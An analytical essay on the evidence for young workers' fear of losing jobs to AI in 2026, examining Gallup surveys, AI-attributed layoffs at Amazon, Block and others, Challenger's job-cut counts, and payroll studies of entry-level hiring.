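Gallup's article compares the 6.8-point reduction with the 19% of all workers who thought in early 2026 that their job would probably be eliminated, and calls it a large share of the total. That exaggerates what better management could achieve, because the reduction applies only to frequent AI users, who made up 28% of employees in February 2026. Even if all of them went from feeling disrespected to feeling fully respected, the 19% would fall by only about two points.

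The two results the article highlights concern feeling respected and feeling that the organization cares. The article calls this protective factor "well-structured management practices", which readers may take to mean clear rules and AI training. An employer could have excellent AI training and treat its staff badly, or the reverse.

The fear seems to do employers some harm too. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated, they were 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another job than when they had no such concern. Their engagement was also 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 higher, both fairly small differences.

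### Whether using AI causes the fear

Gallup's article states that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", but the study can't establish this. Comparing the same worker over time removes fixed differences between people, but not the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. Suppose a bank introduces an AI assistant in the month it announces a restructuring. An analyst there may start using AI every day and also start worrying about her job because of the restructuring. Controls for industry and occupation would not remove the effect of a restructuring at one bank.

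AI adoption and staff cuts probably often coincide. According to Kemp, 23% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI said in February 2026 that their employer was cutting staff, compared with 16% in other organizations. They were also more likely to report disruptive change in the past year (27% compared with 17%).

The fear could also come first. A worker who hears that her department is at risk may start using AI to look more valuable. She may also stop feeling that the organization cares about her, which would make poor management look like a cause of the fear when it was partly a result. To settle this, an employer would have to introduce AI, or train managers, in randomly chosen teams and then measure how afraid people were.

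A separate survey supports the link between AI use and fear. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

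Fear also rose with hours of AI use among workers of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupational group. Each extra ten hours a week went with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher. That is a modest difference, since the median user spent only five hours a week with AI, and five more hours went with a rise of only 1.6 points. The respondents came from Dynata, a commercial panel that people choose to join, so the levels of fear are less reliable than Gallup's.

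People's fear of AI may depend as much on what they use it for as on how long they use it. Users with above-average fear were more likely to use it for tasks such as programming and mathematics. Nearly half of the less fearful users used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who see AI do the core of their job conclude that it could replace them, while those who use it for drafts see it as helpful. But the jobs themselves could also explain the difference, since a programmer may have more reason to worry than a teacher who drafts emails with AI.

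A trial at an American state transportation department comes closer to showing the order of events. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports employees' concerns before and after they tried generative AI. Their worries about accuracy and privacy fell, while their worries about jobs and skills rose. This fits the idea that seeing what AI can do makes people more afraid, although the employees could also have heard worrying news about AI during the trial.

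### Layoffs among users and non-users

Frequent AI users are more afraid, but Gallup found that people who were out of work because of a layoff had tended to use AI less than people with jobs. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell) reports that, in the first quarter of 2026, 62% of the laid-off group had used AI once a year or less in their last job, compared with 50% of current employees. The difference held after Gallup accounted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff.

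The gap in layoffs between workers who used AI and those who didn't was larger in technology. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports layoff rates of 18% for technology workers who used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who used it at least monthly. Across all industries, Gallup's percentages imply that non-users had about 1.6 times the odds of users of being out of work after a layoff. Only 13% of the people who had lost jobs came from technology, so the technology figures may be based on few people.

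Technology workers who used AI at least once a month had a two-thirds lower risk of being laid off, but this doesn't show that using AI protected their jobs. AI use may instead indicate what kind of job someone had. A software company employs programmers, who use AI constantly, but also recruiters and office managers, who may use it less. If the company stops hiring and cuts its recruiters, non-users will lose their jobs more often, even if AI skills had no influence on the decision. Gallup's control for industry doesn't remove this difference, because all these people work in technology, and James and Pendell acknowledge that type of role could explain the gap. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to already hold quality jobs, which makes this explanation more plausible.

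Unemployed people also had to recall how they used AI in a job they no longer held. For a fifth of them, the layoff was more than a year earlier, when fewer people used AI at work. Someone laid off in 2024 may have used AI about as much as was typical then, but look like a non-user compared with employees in 2026. The adjustment for time since the layoff should correct some of this, but it can't correct for poor memory.

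Gallup's method also mixes the risk of a layoff with the difficulty of finding another job. A programmer who lost a job in January and started a new one in February would count as employed. If AI users are rehired faster, they will make up a smaller share of the unemployed even if companies lay them off just as often. That would still suggest that AI skills may help young workers after a layoff.

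The layoff data describe who had lost work by early 2026, while the workers in Gallup's study were thinking about the next five years. The data therefore don't show that frequent users' fears are unfounded.

### Whether pressure makes workers more afraid

The argument that pressure causes fear assumes that employers are pushing young workers to use AI. KPMG and Meta clearly are, but it is unknown how many workers face such pressure, and in 2025 only a minority did.

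The argument also assumes that pressure leads people to use AI more in their real work. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. The mandate led many employees to try the assistant for the first time, but query counts clustered at the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

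The company later revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. It made the change in different branches at different times, so Gong and colleagues could estimate the effect by comparing branches. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. The higher target had mostly added filler, and repeating a question to reach a quota seems unlikely to teach anyone that AI could do their job.

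The next step in the argument is that using AI more makes workers more afraid. Gallup's study, the survey by Hartley and colleagues and the transportation department's trial all support this, but none proves it. They also measure how much people use AI, not whether their employers required it, and people who chose to use AI may react differently from those who had no choice.

Judging staff by their AI use could cause fear more directly. A junior accountant whose review depends on using AI could fear a bad review or a missed promotion, even if she thinks AI is useless. She could still truthfully tell Gallup that technology is unlikely to eliminate her job, so surveys about job displacement would miss this fear.

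A company like the one Gong and colleagues studied could test the argument fairly cheaply by asking employees about job security before and after each branch changed its target. It could then estimate how a stricter mandate affects their fear.

#### The reply that guidance helps

Defenders of workplace AI can reply that young people worry because employers leave them to figure it out alone. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (Reese, 2026) reports a national survey in which anxiety was rising while employers failed to provide training or guidance. Gallup made a similar point about Gen Z in 2025, saying that students whose schools allowed AI were "25% more likely" to feel prepared to use it after graduation. The difference is actually 25 percentage points, which makes those students almost 80% more likely to feel prepared.

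This is weak evidence about job fears because the students were not workers, their schools had allowed AI but hadn't necessarily taught it, and someone can feel prepared to use AI and still fear losing a job to it.

Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 48% of employees whose managers actively support their use of AI are engaged at work, compared with 30% of other employees. Supportive managers also seem to get employees to use AI more often. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that where AI was available, 78% of employees with clearly supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 44% of the rest.

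But if support leads people to use AI more, and frequent use makes them more afraid, support could increase fear in one way while reducing it in another. Makridis's results suggest that feeling respected may cancel out the extra fear, but supporting AI is different from respecting employees. For example, a manager who urges everyone to automate their tasks is supporting AI, but may also frighten the team.

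The argument and the reply can both be right. A company that counts log-ins without explanation could frighten its staff, while another with equally strict requirements could reassure its staff by explaining which work will remain theirs. Gallup advises employers to explain how managers will evaluate AI use and to discuss that use in performance conversations, so it considers some evaluation of staff compatible with good management.

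### Why frequent users can like AI and still fear for their jobs

These results don't necessarily contradict Gallup's Gen Z survey, in which daily users felt much more hopeful and less angry about AI than non-users. How people feel about a technology and whether they expect to lose their job to it are different measures. A junior paralegal may be delighted that AI can summarize a contract in a minute and also realize that her firm will need fewer junior paralegals. She has more reason for both reactions if the tool works well.

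International research has found a similar split. *What is Work For?* (2026) used one index for the threat people saw to their own jobs and industries and another for the threat to society. In Denmark, and especially India, people who used AI at work scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the personal index and 0.17 lower on the societal one. The personal index also covers changes to a job, so it doesn't measure only fear of job loss, and the paper highlights this pattern in only two of its four countries.

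Whether people choose to use AI probably also explains some of the apparent conflict. Gallup asked Gen Z about AI in daily life, where use is mostly voluntary, but employers can require people who hate AI to use it every day. If more employers do this, frequent users at work should become less enthusiastic on average, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

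## How technology layoffs relate to the fear

A company can require its staff to use AI and still keep them all. Layoffs are a more obvious reason for fear, and in early 2026 several large technology companies cut jobs while investing in AI. An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer, or someone counting cuts, names AI as a reason. The term covers four quite different situations:

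- AI already does the work. An insurer lays off claims clerks after its software has handled most claims for six months.
- The employer expects AI to do the work. The insurer lays off the clerks as soon as it buys the software, before anyone knows how well it performs.
- The cut pays for AI. A retailer closes its events team to help pay for data centers, although AI can't run a trade fair.
- AI is a convenient label. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic lets them go and credits AI, which sounds better to investors than admitting the mistake.

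The worker loses a job in all four cases, but someone choosing a career should react to them differently. If software handles claims well, a student who planned to work in claims has good reason to reconsider. If the retailer only needed money, it may hire event planners again when its budget recovers. Layoffs that correct a company's own overhiring provide no evidence about AI.

### The main layoffs from January to April 2026

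Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts. Its reports and the press coverage list these large cuts at technology companies.

| Company | Announced | Jobs | Stated reason | Meaning that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28 January | About 16,000 | Too many layers and too much bureaucracy | Unclear, perhaps paying for AI |
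| Block | 26 February | More than 4,000 | A smaller team with AI tools can do more | Employer expects AI to do the work |
| Dell | March, in its annual filing | Most of the 18,720 technology cuts Challenger counted that month | Challenger reports none | Unclear |
| Meta (Reality Labs) | Under way by March | Challenger gives no figure | A shift toward AI | The cut pays for AI |
| Oracle | Late March | The company released no total | Challenger reports none | Unclear |

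Amazon's cut was the largest with a published total, and it is hard to classify. Amazon (2026) told employees that it was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) reports that the company had also said it planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI, and that its workforce had swelled during the pandemic. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* presents the cut as a way to pay for AI. ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) describes Amazon's performance as booming, so the cut was not a sign of a company in trouble.

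Challenger, Gray & Christmas seems to have accepted Amazon's explanation for at least most of the cut. The firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) attributes only 7,624 of the job cuts announced in January to AI, less than half of Amazon's total. Some of those 7,624 must belong to other companies, because CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) reports that the social media company Pinterest and the chemical manufacturer Dow partly blamed AI for their cuts.

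Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, was much more explicit. It cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, despite what executives called one of its best financial years, according to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote to shareholders that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building", could do more and do it better. Since the company was still building those tools, Dorsey was at least partly describing what he expected AI to do.

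There is also some reason to suspect that AI was a convenient label. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds. The morning after the announcement, its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened. The rise shows how well investors can receive a layoff that a company presents as a bet on AI, though none of this shows that Dorsey was insincere.

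The cuts at Dell and Oracle can't be classified without knowing the companies' reasons. Oracle was spending heavily on data centers, so it may have cut jobs to help pay for AI, but that is a guess. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) links the layoffs in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, to a pivot toward AI. That suggests Meta was moving money from one kind of product to another, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could do the work of the people who left.

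None of these cases clearly shows AI already doing the work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in the March report that AI is visibly replacing jobs at technology companies, where it can take over coding. He is probably right that this happens, given how much code AI now writes. To confirm it for a particular layoff, though, a company would have to show which tasks AI had taken over before the layoff and how well it did them.

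### Which layoffs could have affected the Gen Z survey

Gallup ran the survey from 24 February to 4 March. Respondents could have heard about the layoffs at Amazon and Pinterest before it began. Block announced its cuts on the survey's third day, so people who answered on the first two days can't have been reacting to them. Oracle's layoffs came about three weeks after the survey closed, so they can't have influenced any answers.

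Most of the AI-attributed layoffs of 2026 also came too late to explain the fear in the survey. Employers cited AI for 12,304 job cuts in January and February, or 8% of all cuts announced in those months, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The AI-attributed total reached 142,393 by the end of November, so more than 90% of those cuts came after February.

This timing may have shaped how people interpreted the survey. Gallup published the results on 9 April, a week after Challenger reported that AI was the leading reason for job cuts in March. A journalist writing that week would naturally have connected young workers' sense of risk to the latest layoffs, although the workers had answered the survey before most of those layoffs.

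Earlier layoffs could still help explain why workers saw more risk in 2026 than in March 2025. Employers cited AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025. Subtracting these and January's cuts from Challenger's running total leaves about 17,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined, less than a third of the 2025 figure. One of the best-known cases, Amazon's 14,000 cuts in October, came between the two surveys.

Respondents had also heard predictions of much larger losses. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) describes weeks of "jobpocalypse" warnings before Block's announcement. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, had predicted widespread displacement of white-collar workers within a year to 18 months. Dorsey then predicted that most companies would make cuts like Block's within a year. These predictions could worry a 20-year-old accounting student more than the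 loss of 4,000 jobs at Block, a payments company.

### How many job cuts employers attribute to AI

The latest count attributes 20,992 job cuts in November 2026 to AI, or 28% of that month's total. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) puts AI-attributed cuts for the first 11 months at 142,393, about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The table shows how unevenly the cuts were spread over the year. The figures for July and for August and September come from subtracting one running total from another.

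| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
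| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 5% in 2025 to 21%, both because the number attributed to AI more than doubled and because other cuts fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the first 11 months of 2025, when the federal government was shedding staff.

Challenger counts announced job cuts, not people who have lost their jobs. The count draws on mass layoff data from state labor departments, according to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges. The count leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a long period, and it doesn't separate layoffs from attrition (not replacing people who leave). Some announced cuts are to vacant or planned positions, and some may never happen (CME Group, 2026). Challenger also includes workers who accept early retirement.

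How Challenger records reasons adds further uncertainty. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists cuts under 24 reasons, and these cuts add up to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason. When a company gives several reasons, as many do, Challenger has to decide how to classify its cuts. AI has had its own category since 2023, separate from "technological update", which covers other automation and accounts for very few jobs.

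A few large announcements can sharply change Challenger's monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. If Challenger attributed all of Block's 4,000 cuts to AI, they made up at least 85% of February's AI count. The 16-fold jump from October to November can't reflect a sudden change in what AI could do.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of that jump. It plans to cut between 20% and 30% of its product supply jobs by the end of the decade, and *Human Resources Director* reports that the company gives AI as one reason. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products in November, the most in any industry, and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based. Many of the jobs in November's count may therefore not be cut for years.

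November was also unusual because technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least 14,000 of the cuts attributed to AI must have come from other industries. Insurers, for example, announced 5,711 cuts, their most on record, and one of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000. The two counts are close, but both rely on what companies announce, so their agreement doesn't show that the companies were right about the cause.

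### What laid-off workers give as the reason

In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. James and Pendell report that 1% named AI or automation.

This 1% and Challenger's 21% are shares of very different totals, so the gap between them doesn't show that companies greatly exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. James and Pendell cite federal figures showing 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Challenger counted 60,620 announced cuts that month, because most layoffs are too small for companies to announce. Employers attributed 15,341 of those cuts to AI, equal to about 0.8% of all layoffs and discharges.

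For most of the people Gallup asked, the 2025 figure is a better comparison. Employers cited AI for about 4,600 cuts a month that year, or about 0.2% of all layoffs if total layoffs ran at a similar rate to March 2026. Laid-off workers therefore named AI at least as often as we would expect from the announcements. The comparison is rough, because announced cuts can take months to happen and Gallup reached only people who were still out of work, but it removes the apparent contradiction.

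The 1% could still understate AI's role. Many of the laid-off workers cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their job, and any of these could involve AI. A software firm might halve its support team because a chatbot now answers simple questions, but tell the staff it is reorganizing. A support agent who repeated that explanation to Gallup would not count toward the 1%. Neither would someone laid off to free up money for computing power, unless the employer admitted that was the reason.

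Gallup also asked for only the primary reason, so it missed cases in which AI contributed to a decision without being the main cause. Gallup collected the answers before the spring, when AI-attributed cuts rose sharply, so the share naming AI may well be higher now.

Challenger's count may miss some of AI's influence in the same way. In the first half of 2026, Challenger listed 88,879 cuts, a fifth of the total, under restructuring or cost-cutting. If AI was the real reason for a quarter of those, the AI count for that period would rise by about 22,000, or 22%.

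### Why company statements may overstate AI's role

Companies have several motives to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Zillman (2026), in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*, calls this "AI washing" and says it is meant to win over investors. Some chief executives also expect that linking layoffs to AI will motivate remaining staff to adopt it. Layoffs would then add directly to the pressure to use AI at work, and employees would be learning the tools partly out of fear.

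Nearly 60% of hiring managers reportedly use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because stakeholders take it better than the real reasons (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational*). That figure is a share of managers, so it doesn't show how many AI-attributed layoffs have another cause. A manager who has used the excuse once may have given an accurate reason every other time, and many of these managers probably work at companies that aren't in Challenger's count.

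Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the analytics firm Lightcast, does not see AI replacing workers en masse in her labor market data. But 142,393 cuts in 11 months would be hard to detect in a country with nearly two million layoffs and discharges a month, even if AI had caused all of them. Magrini's observation is therefore evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't show that the companies citing AI are wrong about their own cuts.

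Andy Challenger thinks the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI can do the jobs. If he is right, people can reasonably fear losing a job because of AI even where AI can't replace them. Jobs that companies cut to pay for data centers could return if AI spending slows, while jobs that AI does well and cheaply probably won't.

### Whether layoffs explain young people's fears

Very few young people can have lost a job in an AI-attributed layoff before the survey. About 35.3 million Americans aged 18 to 29 were working in March 2025. Even if all 54,836 AI-attributed job cuts in 2025 had hit that age group, they would have affected only about one in 640 of those workers, or about one person in a sample of roughly 620 employed Gen Zers.

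Layoffs for other reasons are much more common. In the first quarter of 2026, 21% of employees of all ages told Gallup that their employer was cutting staff, while 34% said their employer was growing and 45% reported no change. The balance between growth and cuts may have worsened since then. Lichtenberg reports that American payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November.

Some of the 21% may fear AI even if their employer never mentions it. A junior analyst whose firm is laying people off and has just introduced a chatbot could easily connect the two. But cuts were most common in the federal government, where 38% of employees reported them, compared with 17% at for-profit companies. The federal cuts of 2025 were mainly a political decision, so the 21% is a poor measure of how many workers have seen AI displace someone.

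News of layoffs can spread fear far beyond the people who lose their jobs. A nursing student can read that Block no longer needs 4,000 people and conclude that AI in the workforce is risky, even if she is confident she will find work as a nurse.

The evidence that layoff news raises worry is suggestive but thin. Melody Wilding, an executive coach, told Zillman that her clients' fears seem to spike when big companies announce layoffs, and she expected to hear from them after Oracle's cuts in March. This is her impression rather than a measurement. Her clients are also corporate professionals who pay for career advice, many of them technology executives, so they have more reason than most people to follow such news.

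Zillman cites a global survey of 12,000 people by the consulting firm Mercer, in which the share of employees concerned about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. Layoffs attributed to AI multiplied over the same period, but AI also became far more capable and many more people used it at work. Any of these could have caused the increase in concern.

Another survey, by the job site Indeed, found that more than a third of over 2,000 workers feared AI would hurt their job prospects and career growth. NYSSCPA's *American Workers Fear Artificial Intelligence More Than Burnout* (2026) links this result to Amazon's layoffs only by mentioning them together. The result doesn't show that workers who had heard about the layoffs were more afraid than those who hadn't.

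Job insecurity is also common in places where AI-attributed layoffs have received less attention. In 2025, the payroll company ADP surveyed 39,000 workers in 36 countries. Fewer than one in four felt confident that their job was safe, and the share did not exceed 38% in any country. Layoff news may add to insecurity that many workers would feel anyway.

Gallup's Gen Z survey did not test the effect of layoff news, and none of the published questions covers whether respondents had heard about layoffs or knew anyone who had lost a job. But Block announced layoffs in the middle of the survey, so Gallup could compare workers who answered on 24 and 25 February with those who answered from 27 February onward to see whether the later group was more likely to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

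If about 620 workers took part and half of them answered before the news, the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points, so only a large effect would show up. For anger, the margin would be about 7 points, because Gallup asked the whole sample that question. People who answer a survey promptly may also differ from those who need a reminder. Gallup could allow for that by checking how early and late respondents differed in March 2025.

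Layoffs may matter to young people mainly as a sign of how hard it will be to get hired. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate roles in four months. A graduate who hoped to start there may expect fewer openings and more competition from experienced people who have just lost their jobs. Companies can also hire fewer juniors without laying anyone off, which would not show up in Challenger's count or in Gallup's question to laid-off workers.

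## Whether entry-level hiring data support the fear

Economists have used payroll records, résumés and official unemployment figures to study whether AI is making it harder for beginners to get hired. Young workers' job prospects have worsened in the occupations where AI can do the most, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### How openings can disappear without layoffs

Many office careers begin with routine work. A junior programmer fixes bugs, and a junior lawyer checks contracts for unusual clauses. The employer gets this work done cheaply, and the beginner learns enough to move on to harder problems. If AI takes over the routine work, the employer has less reason to hire beginners but may still need experienced staff, whose work depends more on judgment and on knowing the clients.

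Leaving a post unfilled is easier than dismissing someone because it requires no severance pay, attracts no headlines and is simple to reverse. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, note that firms may respond to new technology by cutting hiring before they lay anyone off. People looking for a first job would then suffer most.

AI could also help beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, describe three effects on the demand for junior staff. AI takes over some of their tasks and speeds up the rest, so fewer people are needed to do them. But it may also make juniors good enough to do work that used to need a senior colleague. In job advertisements, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that companies using AI had increasingly dropped AI-exposed tasks from junior roles, with little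 sign of senior tasks moving to juniors.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, 200 of them juniors. Each year it hires 100 graduates, promotes the 100 juniors who have been there for two years, and loses 100 senior staff to retirement or other employers. It then halves graduate hiring for two years without dismissing anyone.

| Invented firm | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
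| Senior staff | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Junior staff | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Total headcount | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| Graduates hired | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of a job for each of 1,000 applicants | 10% | 5% | 5% |

No one is laid off, so no former employee could tell a pollster that AI had cost them their job. Headcount falls by 10%, which looks like ordinary turnover. But a new graduate is half as likely to be hired as before. The senior staff notice nothing until year 3, when only 50 juniors are ready for promotion.

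Payroll records can show that a firm has fewer beginners, but finding out why is much harder. The table would be the same if the firm had halved its entry-level hiring because of high interest rates.

### The Stanford study of payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study uses payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

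They rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could perform or speed up. Their main measure, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, uses ratings of each task by OpenAI's GPT-4. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and it counts half if that would require extra software built on the model. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks would score 0.5 if a language model alone could halve the time for four of them and extra software could do so for two more.

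Exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers use it there or whether they use it to replace people or to help them. The ratings are also a few years old, and AI can now do far more. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other measures, so their findings don't depend on this set of ratings.

The economists divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is

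1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%.

The 19% is a gap relative to growth elsewhere, and 11% of the jobs actually disappeared. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so employers were not abandoning these occupations altogether. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Exposed occupations employed 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample in 2022. If this age group's employment in those occupations had grown by 10%, as it did in the others, its total employment would also have grown by 10%. Instead, it fell by about 2%.

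The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But employers are replacing fewer of the workers who do leave.

#### Shocks to individual firms

A gap like this could also arise if young people in exposed occupations tended to work for struggling firms. The Stanford economists checked this by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of a bank freezing all hiring, for example, because the freeze affects both kinds of job. The comparison still includes the effects of decisions that affect some occupations more than others, such as moving only the bank's programming jobs abroad.

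With this control, the 2025 versions of the study reported relative declines of 13% and then 16% for young workers in exposed jobs. The evidence has since weakened. The economists improved how they match jobs to occupations, then applied the August 2025 sample rules to the new data. The decline for the most exposed group is now about 5%, which is less than half what they found under those rules in 2025 and could be due to chance. The decline for the second most exposed group is about 12% and statistically significant. Under looser rules that admit more firms, the declines are about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the second, both statistically significant.

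The comparison within firms still points to a decline, but the size of that decline depends on technical choices. The most exposed group also shows the smaller decline, which fits poorly with the AI explanation. The economists now present the 19% gap first, which requires no statistical model but rules out fewer other explanations.

### The Harvard study of companies that adopted AI

The Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger compared companies instead of occupations. The first version of their working paper covered nearly 62 million workers and found that junior employment had fallen by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI. The May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms and puts the decline at about 9%. Both percentages measure the change in the number of junior staff employed, not in the number hired.

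Companies rarely announce when they start using AI, so the economists inferred it from almost 200 million job advertisements. They searched for words related to generative AI, then used a language model to identify advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people who would build the technology into the company's work. They counted a company as an adopter if it had posted at least one such job, and 10,433 companies had done so by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs, because large companies were more likely to adopt.

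From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other companies. In early 2023 it began to fall at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors inside each company, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole workforce, and again found a drop of roughly 9%.

Some of these companies posted their first integrator job as late as 2025, so AI they had already installed can't explain all of a decline that began in 2023. The economists therefore also tracked junior employment relative to the date of each company's first posting. They found no significant difference between adopters and other companies in the two years before adoption. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

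Again, the main cause was slower hiring. Junior workers at companies that adopted AI became less likely to leave, and slightly more of them were promoted. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies may have stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, which would explain why the decline started so quickly. If those companies expected too much of AI, they may start hiring again.

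Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so something else about adopters could be reducing their junior hiring. The economists allowed for trends that affect juniors and seniors differently in each industry, and they found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. The study also misclassifies firms as non-adopters if their staff use chatbots but they have no integrator, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

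Even if the study is right about adopters, the effect on the whole job market could be small. If adopters employ 16% of juniors, a 9% decline in their junior jobs removes about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data. Other companies may have hired some of the people adopters turned away. Graduates set on working for a large company that has adopted AI have more reason to worry.

### Other explanations for the decline

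The Stanford economists tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in some way other than AI exposure. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind that of the least exposed group.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
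|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

#### Education

Controlling for education cuts the gap by half or more. In the sample of firms observed since 2018, the remaining 9.1-point gap is only weakly significant, and with all three controls the 95% range runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. In the other sample, neither of the two smallest estimates is statistically significant. Jobs for educated beginners may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, employers may think people who studied during the pandemic learned less.

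Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI has its effect. Generative AI is best at the knowledge that schools and textbooks teach, so it threatens graduates' jobs most. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates could therefore remove much of the effect they are trying to measure. They also found a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which poor university teaching can't explain.

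Both arguments are reasonable, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The economists treat the figures with and without the education control as the two ends of a range.

#### Trends before ChatGPT

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming as saying that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline.

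In the payroll records, too, the decline began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the early pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022. Relative employment has since fallen to 17 points below its level before the boom. If companies had only been correcting their overhiring, the decline should have stopped once the boom was reversed.

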